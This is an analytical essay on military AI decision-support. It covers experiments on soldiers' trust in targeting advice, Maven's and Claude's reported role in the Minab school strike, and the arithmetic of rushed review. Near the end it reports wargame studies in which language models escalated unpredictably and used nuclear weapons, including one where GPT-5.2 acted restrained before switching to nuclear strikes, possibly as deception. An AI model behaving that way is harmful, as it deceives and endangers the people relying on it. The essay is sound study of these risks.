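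In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), the Israeli legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The difference was larger when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information.

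This study is the best available evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. The sample was large, the participants belonged to a military with experience of such systems, and the software resembled a real one. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the assumption so often, with so little evidence, that it risks becoming conventional wisdom.

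But the study measured willingness to approve, not accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of 100 proposed strikes are justified. Officers approve 80 when human analysts propose them and 70 when a computer does. These officers are warier of the computer, yet at least 20 of the strikes they approve on its advice are unjustified. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, which is right on this comparison because people did not favour the machine over the analysts. The comparison can't rule out over-reliance, because people may rely too much on both.

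It is also unclear whether the wariness was a mistake, or algorithm aversion in the strict sense. An officer who knows that human analysts can answer questions, but doesn't know how often the computer is wrong, has a fair reason to treat the same sentence differently depending on whether it came from an analyst or the computer.

The effect of extra information fits this explanation. When officers know little about a target, the source is one of the few things they can judge, and it matters less once they can see more of the evidence. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. That would be a benefit, but the disappearance of the gap doesn't prove it. More detail might help an officer spot a bad target, or it might make a bad target look as well researched as a good one. To find out which, experimenters would have to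 include targets they knew to be wrong and count how many the officers approved.

Whether the computer recommends striking or holding fire may also matter. An officer who doubts a proposed strike can usually decline it or ask for more information. On the USS Vincennes, however, trusting the computer was the cautious choice. Distrust would prevent deaths when the computer wrongly proposes a target but cause them when it correctly identifies a civilian. A finding that soldiers are reluctant to strike on a computer's advice therefore doesn't show that they would follow its advice to hold fire.

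### Advice that nobody could check

In other experiments on decisions to kill, people have deferred to a machine to an alarming degree. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 students and then 423 adults online to play the operator of an armed drone. None of them took part as soldiers. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation left by a drone strike.

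In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes, when in fact it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

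When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online adults in 67.3 per cent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, and the online adults' fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The online adults' final answers were worse than chance, as one would expect when people who are usually right keep changing their answers.

The students did much the same whether the robot was in the room or only a projection. In the online version, even a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box persuaded people to change their minds 65.1 per cent of the time. People who thought the robot intelligent were more likely to change their minds, which suggests that they believed it was good at the task and were not just being polite.

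Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and by the definition used here it was, because random advice deserves no trust. They suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty, given how often it disagreed. That would have been very difficult. Suppose the robot had really been right 90 per cent of the time. It would still have disagreed with a student who was right 72 per cent of the time in about a third of the trials:

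0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 ≈ 0.32

That comes to about four disagreements in 12 trials, and the students experienced six. Without feedback, nobody could reliably tell a useless robot from an excellent one on that evidence. The participants' mistake was to assume at the start that the robot was competent, and an officer with a newly delivered system could easily do the same.

An experiment for the Australian Army had nearly the opposite result. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each watched 12 short video clips as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun protecting a patrol. A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a phone or a camera, and the trainee could shoot by clicking the mouse. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only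 after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

Neither correct nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. There was room for correct labels to help, because the trainees were shooting people who held cameras. In one of the two sets of clips, they were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it does not support the idea that soldiers automatically believe the software.

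Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees may have ignored the labels because the instructions warned that some might be wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's robot also warned people that it was fallible and they followed it anyway. Dobos and colleagues more convincingly suggest that the trainees could see the stranger and trusted what they saw. The drone operators, by contrast, had only a fading memory of a symbol to rely on.

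The drone experiments also support one part of the Israeli result. Participants were less likely to reverse their answer when they had identified a target as civilian than when they had identified it as enemy, so they followed the robot more readily when it advised them to spare people than to kill. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to do harm than to bad advice to refrain. Even so, bad advice persuaded many participants to fire.

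### What officers say they trust

Senior officers decide which systems their subordinates will use, though they may never look at a label on a screen themselves. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a *conjoint* experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary systems with varying features, to measure how much each feature matters.

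The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise and left people some control. International oversight also increased their trust. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko argues that this contradicts earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an article about his research, reports that service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent.

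These answers are much better evidence of what officers believe they should trust than of what they would do when tired and working through a list of targets. The students in Skitka's study, for example, underrated their monitoring program but still followed it too often.

A more direct reason to separate trust from use is that officers can approve systems they don't trust, as Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*. An officer might do so because a superior wants the system, because the enemy has one, or because the alternative is worse. Once the system is in service, standing procedures may determine how much its operators rely on it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if those procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not operator bias. The Army's training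 of its Patriot crews before the Iraq war is an example. A survey of those crews might have found healthy scepticism about computers, but it would have been little help in predicting what they would do when a missile symbol appeared.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no comparison between them can isolate a single cause.

| Experiment | Participants | Did they judge before getting advice? | Could they check the advice? | Main result |
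|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 civilians | Yes | In the easier rounds | Changed 23% of answers after advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Yes | In the easier rounds | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | No | Better with more detailed information | Less willing to approve strikes on a computer's intelligence |
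| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | Yes | No | Gave way in most disagreements |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | No | Yes, by looking | No significant effect of labels |

The explanation that best fits these results is that people defer less when they can check the advice. They deferred most often in the drone experiments, where they had nothing to check it against. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide in the easier rounds, and wrong advice seldom misled them. The Australian trainees had the target in front of them, and the labels had no detectable influence. But checking also takes attention. Skitka's students had gauges to check but were also busy flying, whereas participants in the newer experiments had one job at a time.

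The effect of judging first is harder to determine. People who have already given an answer may want to defend it, so experiments that ask for an answer before giving advice may make people look more independent than they would be at work, where targeting software normally presents its assessment before the officer has formed one. But Holbrook's participants judged first and still gave way, while the Australians saw the labels from the start and weren't swayed. Judging first seems to offer little protection to people who doubt their own answer and can't check it. In the drone experiments, participants who kept their answers had started with an average confidence of about 66 out of 100, compared with about 49 for those who gave way.

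Higher stakes seem to make people more cautious about killing on a machine's advice. The Israeli personnel became more reluctant as the expected collateral damage rose, and the drone operators were slower to change their judgement from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. But Holbrook's participants, who had just seen pictures of children who might die if they were wrong, still deferred to the machine in most disagreements. They had no safe choice, because the instructions said that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. People who are unsure and must choose between two disasters may welcome any advice, while an officer who can decline a strike may do so when the advice comes from a computer.

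Time pressure probably matters a great deal, but these experiments provide little evidence about it. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers about 3 or 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time, hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so any of these could explain the increase. The drone operators had no time limit, and none of the experiments reproduced the conditions a Patriot crew faces.

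The participants in the Israeli experiment were not in danger, and none of their decisions killed anyone. They also knew researchers would examine their answers, which encourages people to be careful. Disputed press reports from Gaza describe officers approving targets within seconds. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because people may behave differently when there are hundreds of targets and no researcher is watching.

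The experiments were also very short. The aircraft task had ten scored rounds, and the drone and Australian experiments had 12 trials each. The median West Point cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, whereas complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the 1993 flight-simulation experiment. The advice in the aircraft and drone tasks was also wrong about half the time, while a system that an army uses may be right for weeks before it makes a serious mistake.

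## What happens to human review when targets arrive faster than people can examine them?

The people in those experiments judged 10 or 12 cases each. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, the US military's targeting software suggested roughly 1,000 targets, according to reports that The Decoder summarises. With a list that long, the time officers have for each target may matter more than how much they trust the software.

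Faster software can take over clerical work and leave reviewers more time to think, as long as commanders don't use all the time it saves to attack more targets.

### From sensor data to an approved strike

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the American software, began with *computer vision*, which picks out objects such as vehicles in images and video. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that the military began using it in the wars in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines the computer vision results with other intelligence in a single program.

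In the war with Iran, Maven collected radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and merged them into one picture of the battlefield. Staff also used it to find the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, and to generate courses of action that covered the direction of attack and the munitions. This description comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The software can also suggest targets and help staff rank them, but a person approves each strike.

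*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, however, attributes the 1,000 suggestions on the first day to Claude, working inside Maven. The difference may be partly one of wording, since a point of interest becomes a target only when somebody adopts it. It still matters to an investigator trying to find where a mistake entered the process.

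The best-known figure for Maven's speed is from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). The corps's first experiment, in August 2020, had not gone especially well. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it.

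That comparison measures labour, not accuracy. Many of the 2,000 presumably spent their days copying data from one system to another, and the Army loses nothing by sparing them that. But others may have noticed mistakes as they copied, and the ratio of 100 to one doesn't measure how much of that checking was lost.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most widely repeated claim about rushed review concerns Israel's use of similar systems in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an account based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described two systems, the Gospel, which recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. Officers, by their account, often spent about 20 seconds on a name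 before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

The Israeli military denied this, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Talbert (2026) calls the reporting "politically contested" in *The Triage Trap* and avoids basing his argument on it.

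Some of the disagreement may arise because the two sides are describing different steps of the review. A 20-second approval is alarming if nobody else has examined the evidence, but much less so if an analyst has already spent an hour on the file and the approving officer is only confirming the result. The officers describe the first situation and the military describes something closer to the second. Only records of who checked what, and for how long, could show which was usual. The Israeli personnel in the experiment were warier of intelligence from a computer than from a human officer, which makes blind deference less likely as a general habit but doesn't rule out hasty approvals.

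### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, while Iranian state media put the total at 168. The school, which had its own website by 2026, stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

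The US government has been slow to explain what happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was nearly finished and promised to publish an unclassified version (Stars and Stripes, 2026). By 23 October the Pentagon had not published it or announced a release date.

In September, the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd, where it said 22 civilians died. Central Command denies responsibility for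 the Lamerd strike.

A missile that hits the building it was aimed at points to a mistake in the target list, and leaks from the investigation describe one. The preliminary inquiry blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Just Security. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was lost among systems that did not share data. In July, CNN reported in a story carried by KEYT that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

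Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, anonymous officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, as Gizmodo noted, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. Central Command declined to comment. In October, Bloomberg reported a larger role for the software, citing people involved in the internal review. According to the findings summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

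These accounts are compatible. People kept a record that was years out of date, the software turned it into a recommendation, and other people accepted that recommendation. If Bloomberg's sources are right, accepting it was an error of commission, which did not require Maven to malfunction. But no official finding has established that AI contributed to the deaths, and the outdated record could have led to the same strike without AI.

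Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because comparing old and new satellite images, or just searching the internet, would have exposed it. He is probably right about the comparison. By his own account, though, reviewers looked over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and sent one for computer analysis only if they noticed something odd. A person therefore had to find an anomaly before the tool that was best at finding them would run.

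The Pentagon was also losing the staff who might have caught the mistake. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which exists to prevent civilian casualties, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a report that The Intercept (2026) obtained. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the school site. Meanwhile, hundreds of locations joined the potential target lists in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post.

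### Minutes per target

To illustrate the effect of a longer target list, suppose 20 reviewers each work ten hours a day, for a combined 12,000 minutes a day. The reviewers never reject a correct proposal, and the force attacks every target they approve.

| Proposals in a day | Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Wrong strikes | Time per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | Half | 50 | 12 minutes |
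| 1,000 | 1% | A fifth | 8 | 12 minutes |
| 20,000 | 1% | A fifth | 160 | 36 seconds |

As in the earlier accuracy paradox example, the more accurate machine in the second row more than makes up for its less watchful reviewers. In the third row the machine is just as accurate, but wrong strikes rise to 160. The more accurate machine loses its advantage over the original at 6,250 proposals a day.

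About 5 per cent of strikes in the first row are wrong, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in the third. Although the error rate falls by a factor of more than six, the number of mistakes more than triples. A military spokesman who cited only the third row's error rate would be telling the truth but could still mislead people.

The third row also rests on a generous assumption, that reviewers catch as many errors in 36 seconds as in 12 minutes. If they caught none, wrong strikes would rise from 160 to 200. So even on that assumption, human review prevents only a fifth of wrong strikes. The officer who decides how many targets the staff must process each day has far more influence over the total than any reviewer.

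Using one error rate for a whole war is a simplification, because accuracy varies with conditions. Figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and at under 30 per cent in bad conditions. The software has changed a lot since then, so those figures are out of date. But a force that measures its error rate on a clear day and plans its reviewers' workload around it could have far too few reviewers in bad weather.

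Reviewers could give 19,000 routine proposals ten seconds each and still have almost nine minutes for each of the 1,000 most doubtful. That works only if somebody can tell which ones are doubtful. Minab was a fixed site that the military had listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so it would have looked routine to anyone reading the label. But the database contained warnings about the age of the intelligence, and anyone who sorted the list by age would have seen Minab as doubtful. Commanders seem to have had a usable way to pick out the risky targets and not to have used it.

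Adding reviewers would help as well. Giving all 20,000 proposals 12 minutes each would take 400 people, which is a large staff but far fewer than the 2,000 the Army used for targeting in 2003. By the reported figures for Lavender, one officer spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would need about 206 hours, or three weeks' work. At 12 minutes each, 20 officers could review them in 37 days. If the reporting is accurate, the size of the list didn't force anyone to approve names in 20 seconds, but the wish to strike quickly or a shortage of officers qualified to judge may have.

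### Options that never reach the commander

This arithmetic concerns wrong proposals that reach a reviewer. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, is more concerned about alternatives that never appear. In what he calls the *triage trap*, software filters the options before the commander weighs them, and "what the model elevates becomes the decision".

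Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, in which the commander can still see the other plausible targets. In the triage trap, the software has already dropped the competing explanations, so the commander sees only one target and can only approve or refuse it. Teaching the commander to be more sceptical of the recommendation would do little good, because the alternatives would still be missing.

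Talbert saw a small version of this problem in a training exercise, where he was on the team playing the enemy. His team's AI was monitoring video from a hotel when a man from the opposing team left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The software found no good match, so it gave that camera a lower priority and other cameras a higher one. Nothing had malfunctioned, but an analyst went back to the footage only because a different sensor suggested that the man had left. The analyst then recognised him by his uneven walk.

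An enemy can exploit this by learning what the software ranks highly. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real forces, and the attacking side lost about half its strength. He concedes that the reports give few details.

Some filtering is unavoidable, even without computers. A commander who received all 20,000 proposals with every rival interpretation attached would be no better informed than one who received a single target. Talbert's argument is strongest when the filter is hidden and the decision can wait. He accepts that machines may have to act faster than people can in missile defence, where there are only seconds to respond.

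Minab fits his description only in part. The analyst's note about changes at the site never reached the people approving targets, so they were never shown a crucial alternative, that the building was no longer military. But badly connected databases kept the note from them, and there is no evidence that an AI filter did. According to CNN, senior commanders did know of the warnings about old intelligence and went ahead anyway, and a rule about displaying alternatives can't help much when the people in charge ignore what is displayed.

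### When an army can strike every lawful target

The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that faster targeting could make war much more destructive even if the software makes no mistakes, every target is lawful, and the reviewers have all the time they want.

The laws of war permit some attacks but don't require anyone to carry them out. Armies have often left lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they lacked the means to find and strike them all. AI brings what an army can do closer to what the law allows. In his own essay, Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Over a year that is 18,250 targets, about 180 times as many.

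The laws of war also accept some civilian deaths if they are not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If each of those strikes killed one civilian on average, and every strike passed the legal test, the slow process would kill 100 civilians in a year and the fast one 18,250. A reviewer whose job is to catch unlawful strikes would have nothing to reject in either case.

Shany and Shereshevsky consider tightening the rule, for example by presuming a strike illegal if software helped find the target and civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky warns that a defender might respond by moving more of its forces among civilians.

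He acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. He also leaves open whether a state fighting a bitter war in a city would destroy much less without the software, or would attack as many targets as its human staff could find. The answer depends largely on what was limiting the number of attacks. If an air force has 200 bombs for the day and already knows of 1,000 targets, a longer list adds no strikes. It might save lives by letting the commander choose targets farther from civilians. If the air force has bombs to spare and no targets, every new target may become a strike.

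Other limits may weaken soon. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that faster targeting makes artillery units run out of ammunition quickly, and they propose using AI to speed up resupply. They also want to shorten the 72 hours that planners need to prepare a day's air sorties. Both are reasonable goals for an army, but achieving them would remove two of the practical limits that Shereshevsky's argument relies on.

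The clearest case is a small one from Syria in 2019. During the American raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven's computer vision detected a van that the people watching had missed, which allowed the ground commander to call in an attack on it. Two men were killed, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Shabibi reports that the US military rejected his claim, so whether the strike was a mistake remains in dispute.

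### The case for speed

Slow, heavily staffed targeting also kills civilians by mistake. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both before Maven. At Minab the original mistake was also human and had been in the records for years, so a shortage of time on the day can't be the whole explanation.

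Since then Central Command has turned to software to help prevent a repeat. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. It still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases. Computers are better than people at checking thousands of old records against recent images, so the Pentagon would probably make no one safer by going back to doing it by hand.

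Faster software can also give reviewers more time to judge each target. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 targets arrive a day and each of the 20 reviewers has 12 minutes per target. Finding the files takes nine minutes, which leaves three for judging the evidence. If software cuts the search to one minute, reviewers have 11 minutes to judge each target. With 3,000 targets a day they are back to three minutes, and with 4,000 they have only two. A commander could therefore triple the number of targets without reducing the original time for judgement, but reviewers would then gain no extra time from the software.

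Commanders under pressure will probably take the extra targets. Talbert thinks they will readily choose speed "when every metric rewards momentum and none rewards deliberation". The reports from Iran fit his prediction. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, but CNN's sources described commanders too rushed to re-verify old intelligence. The war's opening day is an extreme case, because surprise gives an attacker a military reason to strike as much as possible at once, so it is weaker evidence about the following weeks.

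It is still unclear whether AI-supported targeting has reduced civilian harm overall. Shabibi's analysis of Maven's early years in Somalia found more civilian harm after the system was introduced, and no evidence that the system had reduced it. But the military keeps secret how many of its strikes used Maven's algorithms, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of a more intense war.

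## Have more capable machines answered the 1985 objections?

More capable machines have largely answered one of the objections, because the AI of late 2026 has much of the everyday knowledge that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman said computers lacked. Greater capability has done far less to answer the others, which concern events nobody has seen before, enemies who adapt, and political choices that no calculation can settle. The 1985 article also omits a serious argument that people's judgement is weakest in the conditions where armed forces rely on it most.

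### Common sense

The 1985 article describes a friend who follows directions to a house and has to cope with a fallen tree on the way. Today's language models give sensible advice about the tree, although nobody wrote them rules about trees. They got their background knowledge by learning to predict enormous quantities of text. General-purpose models also write software and prove new theorems. The claim that computers lack the common sense of a small child was a fair description of the expert systems of the time, but not of the best AI now.

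This knowledge extends to war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis, choosing from 30 possible moves. He described the moves in words, without numbers to show their severity. The models worked out the order of severity, and they treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as a major threshold without detailed instructions about thresholds. Someone would have had to write both the order and the threshold into an expert system.

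Language models still have odd gaps. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames with AI players in which France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened in the game. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the model was repeating the historical record instead of reasoning about the position, though they acknowledge that their testing was limited. Expert systems failed when they had no rule for a case, whereas a language model can fail by giving an answer that belongs to a different case, which is harder to notice because the answer sounds well informed.

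### Testing for a war that has not happened

Engineers normally measure how often a system fails by testing it on a sample of the cases it will face. An army can do this for software that finds vehicles in satellite images by collecting thousands of images, having people label them, and counting the software's mistakes. It can't collect a sample of nuclear wars because, as Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, there are none to observe.

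Simulated crises don't fill the gap, however many there are. If a system gets through *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on cases of that kind is probably below about 3 ÷ *n*. So 3,000 faultless simulations would suggest less than one failure in 1,000. But suppose that one real crisis in ten differs from every simulation in some way that matters, and that nobody knows how the system would perform in it. The highest overall failure rate consistent with the tests is then

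0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10

or about one in ten. Three million simulations would shrink the first term almost to nothing and leave the second where it was. The share of crises that will be unlike the simulations is also a guess, because nobody can count surprises in advance.

Gerras and Hill, who teach at the US Army War College, reply in *Meat Versus Machines* that the objection about scarce data relies on an outdated picture of how AI learns. They are right that recent models can do well at a task after seeing a few examples of it, or none, and this weakens the objection. But it shows only that a machine might perform well, and without real cases nobody can measure whether it performs well enough to rely on.

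No general has fought a nuclear war either. But officers differ, so one may notice what another overlooks. League and Dawson observe that every copy of a model has the same biases, so running it 1,000 times makes the answer more precise but not more accurate.

### An enemy who studies the machine

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) expect that if AI becomes good at solving a military problem, a shrewd enemy will try to change the problem. The enemy might corrupt the data the software learns from. It might also avoid the battles that suit the software, and instead spread disinformation or try to split an alliance. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive.

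Widely available language models create another vulnerability. A government that knows which model its rival's staff consult could give that model the same crisis thousands of times and learn what it tends to recommend. League and Dawson expect such knowledge to help states predict each other's decisions.

A game in Payne's study shows how a forecast can fail when an opponent changes its behaviour. For 18 turns, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made mostly restrained moves, sometimes milder than the ones it had announced. On the final turn, Google's Gemini 3 Flash forecast that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini's forecast failed because it was based, reasonably, on GPT-5.2's earlier moves. Payne leaves open whether the earlier restraint was part of a plan, but a planned deception would have worked in the same way.

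Human commanders fall for such tricks too, and computers can now adapt to them faster. In DARPA's story about the four aircraft that split up, engineers needed several days to rewrite the radar's software. A current model can take account of a new manoeuvre as soon as somebody describes it, so a trick works for less time, provided somebody survived the first encounter and understood what happened.

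### What a war is for

A country with better predictions still has to decide what it should want. Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use *prediction* to mean filling in missing information, such as whether an approaching aircraft is an airliner, and *judgement* to mean deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Evaluating a military situation involves both, because it means working out what the situation is and how much it matters.

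Consider again the illustrative crisis in which a single missile alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real. Let *p* be that chance, *B* the benefit of launching before a real attack lands instead of waiting, and *H* the harm of launching on a false alarm. Launching is worthwhile only if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

At 91 per cent, the odds are about ten to one that the attack is real, so the answer depends on whether *H* is more than ten times *B*. Two leaders who agree on every fact can still decide differently. One who thinks that starting a nuclear war by mistake is 100 times worse than retaliating late will wait, while one who cares mainly about saving the missiles in their silos may launch. A better computer might give them a more accurate figure than 91 per cent, but it could not work out from radar data how bad a mistaken war would be.

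People can sometimes make a judgement beforehand and have a machine apply it many times. A navy might decide that in wartime its guns should fire at anything small and fast that comes straight at a ship. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this fails when the right choice depends on details nobody could specify in advance. In those cases, more predictions require more human judgement, including from junior soldiers.

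The line between prediction and judgement is less clear than it looked in 2020. A language model can read a commander's orders and past decisions and predict part of her judgement, namely how she would weigh the outcomes. This could be useful for routine choices, but she may have changed her mind since. A government also has the authority to set a war's aims, whether or not a computer can predict them.

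Nor has AI changed the political fact behind the 1985 warning, that two countries could destroy each other in less than an hour.

### The case for handing over more

Human judgement has a poor record against even simple calculations. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical rules. As Gerras and Hill recount, he found that the rules, often very crude, matched or beat the clinicians. Experts can be overconfident, give weight to irrelevant details, and reach different conclusions when they look at the same information twice.

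Inconsistency alone can make judgements much less accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst's usual way of weighing the evidence has a correlation of 0.6 with what happens. Mood and fatigue add random variation, so her judgements from two readings of the same files correlate at only 0.5. Her actual judgements will then have a correlation with events of 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42. A formula that applied her usual weights every time would bring the correlation back to 0.6 without any extra information.

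Some experts have excellent intuition. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters who quickly matched a new fire to similar ones they remembered and chose a good response. Gerras and Hill use three conditions from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to explain when such intuition is trustworthy: the environment must be regular enough to learn from, the expert must get repeated practice in it, and feedback must be quick and clear. War seldom meets any of these conditions, and officers who make bad decisions may not survive to learn from them.

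The journal introduced the essay as a forecast that military AI would surpass even the most experienced commanders. Gerras and Hill's conclusion is narrower. They reject the assumption that human judgement will always be superior, and they want the armed forces to test whether it is better and use it as a standard for machines to beat.

They are persuasive about commanders. But the irregularity of war also weakens statistical rules, which need many past cases with known outcomes. Hospitals can find out which patients relapsed, but no ministry has records of hundreds of nuclear crises showing how each would have ended if the leader had waited.

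Simulated practice is a partial solution. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, point to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go within hours by playing against itself. Those games have fixed rules and an undisputed winner. A machine can train on a million simulated wars in the same way and become superb at the war its designers imagined, but a real war may be different.

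Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky and can lead to targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines should work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

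Gerras and Hill's case for machines is strongest when there are thousands of recorded outcomes, everyone agrees on the goal, and conditions have changed little since the data were collected. One example is identifying aircraft near a busy air route in peacetime, which the computer on the USS Vincennes did correctly. Goldfarb and Lindsay's case for people is strongest when data are scarce and the aims are disputed, as when a government has to decide whether a rival intends to start a war and what it would sacrifice to prevent one. A task can move from the first category to the second overnight, because years of peacetime radar tracks may be a poor guide on the first day of a war.

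Even in strategy and command, Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument doesn't require people to be good at the job. People may predict a rival's intentions badly, as Gerras and Hill would expect, and still have to decide what a war is worth. A sensible division of work would let software estimate likelihoods where it has a tested record and keep those estimates separate from the recommendation, so a leader could see which part was a forecast and which was a value judgement.

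### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have simulated crises to see what language models would recommend. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Schneider and her co-authors found that all five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date. Payne's February 2026 study used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have also overtaken.

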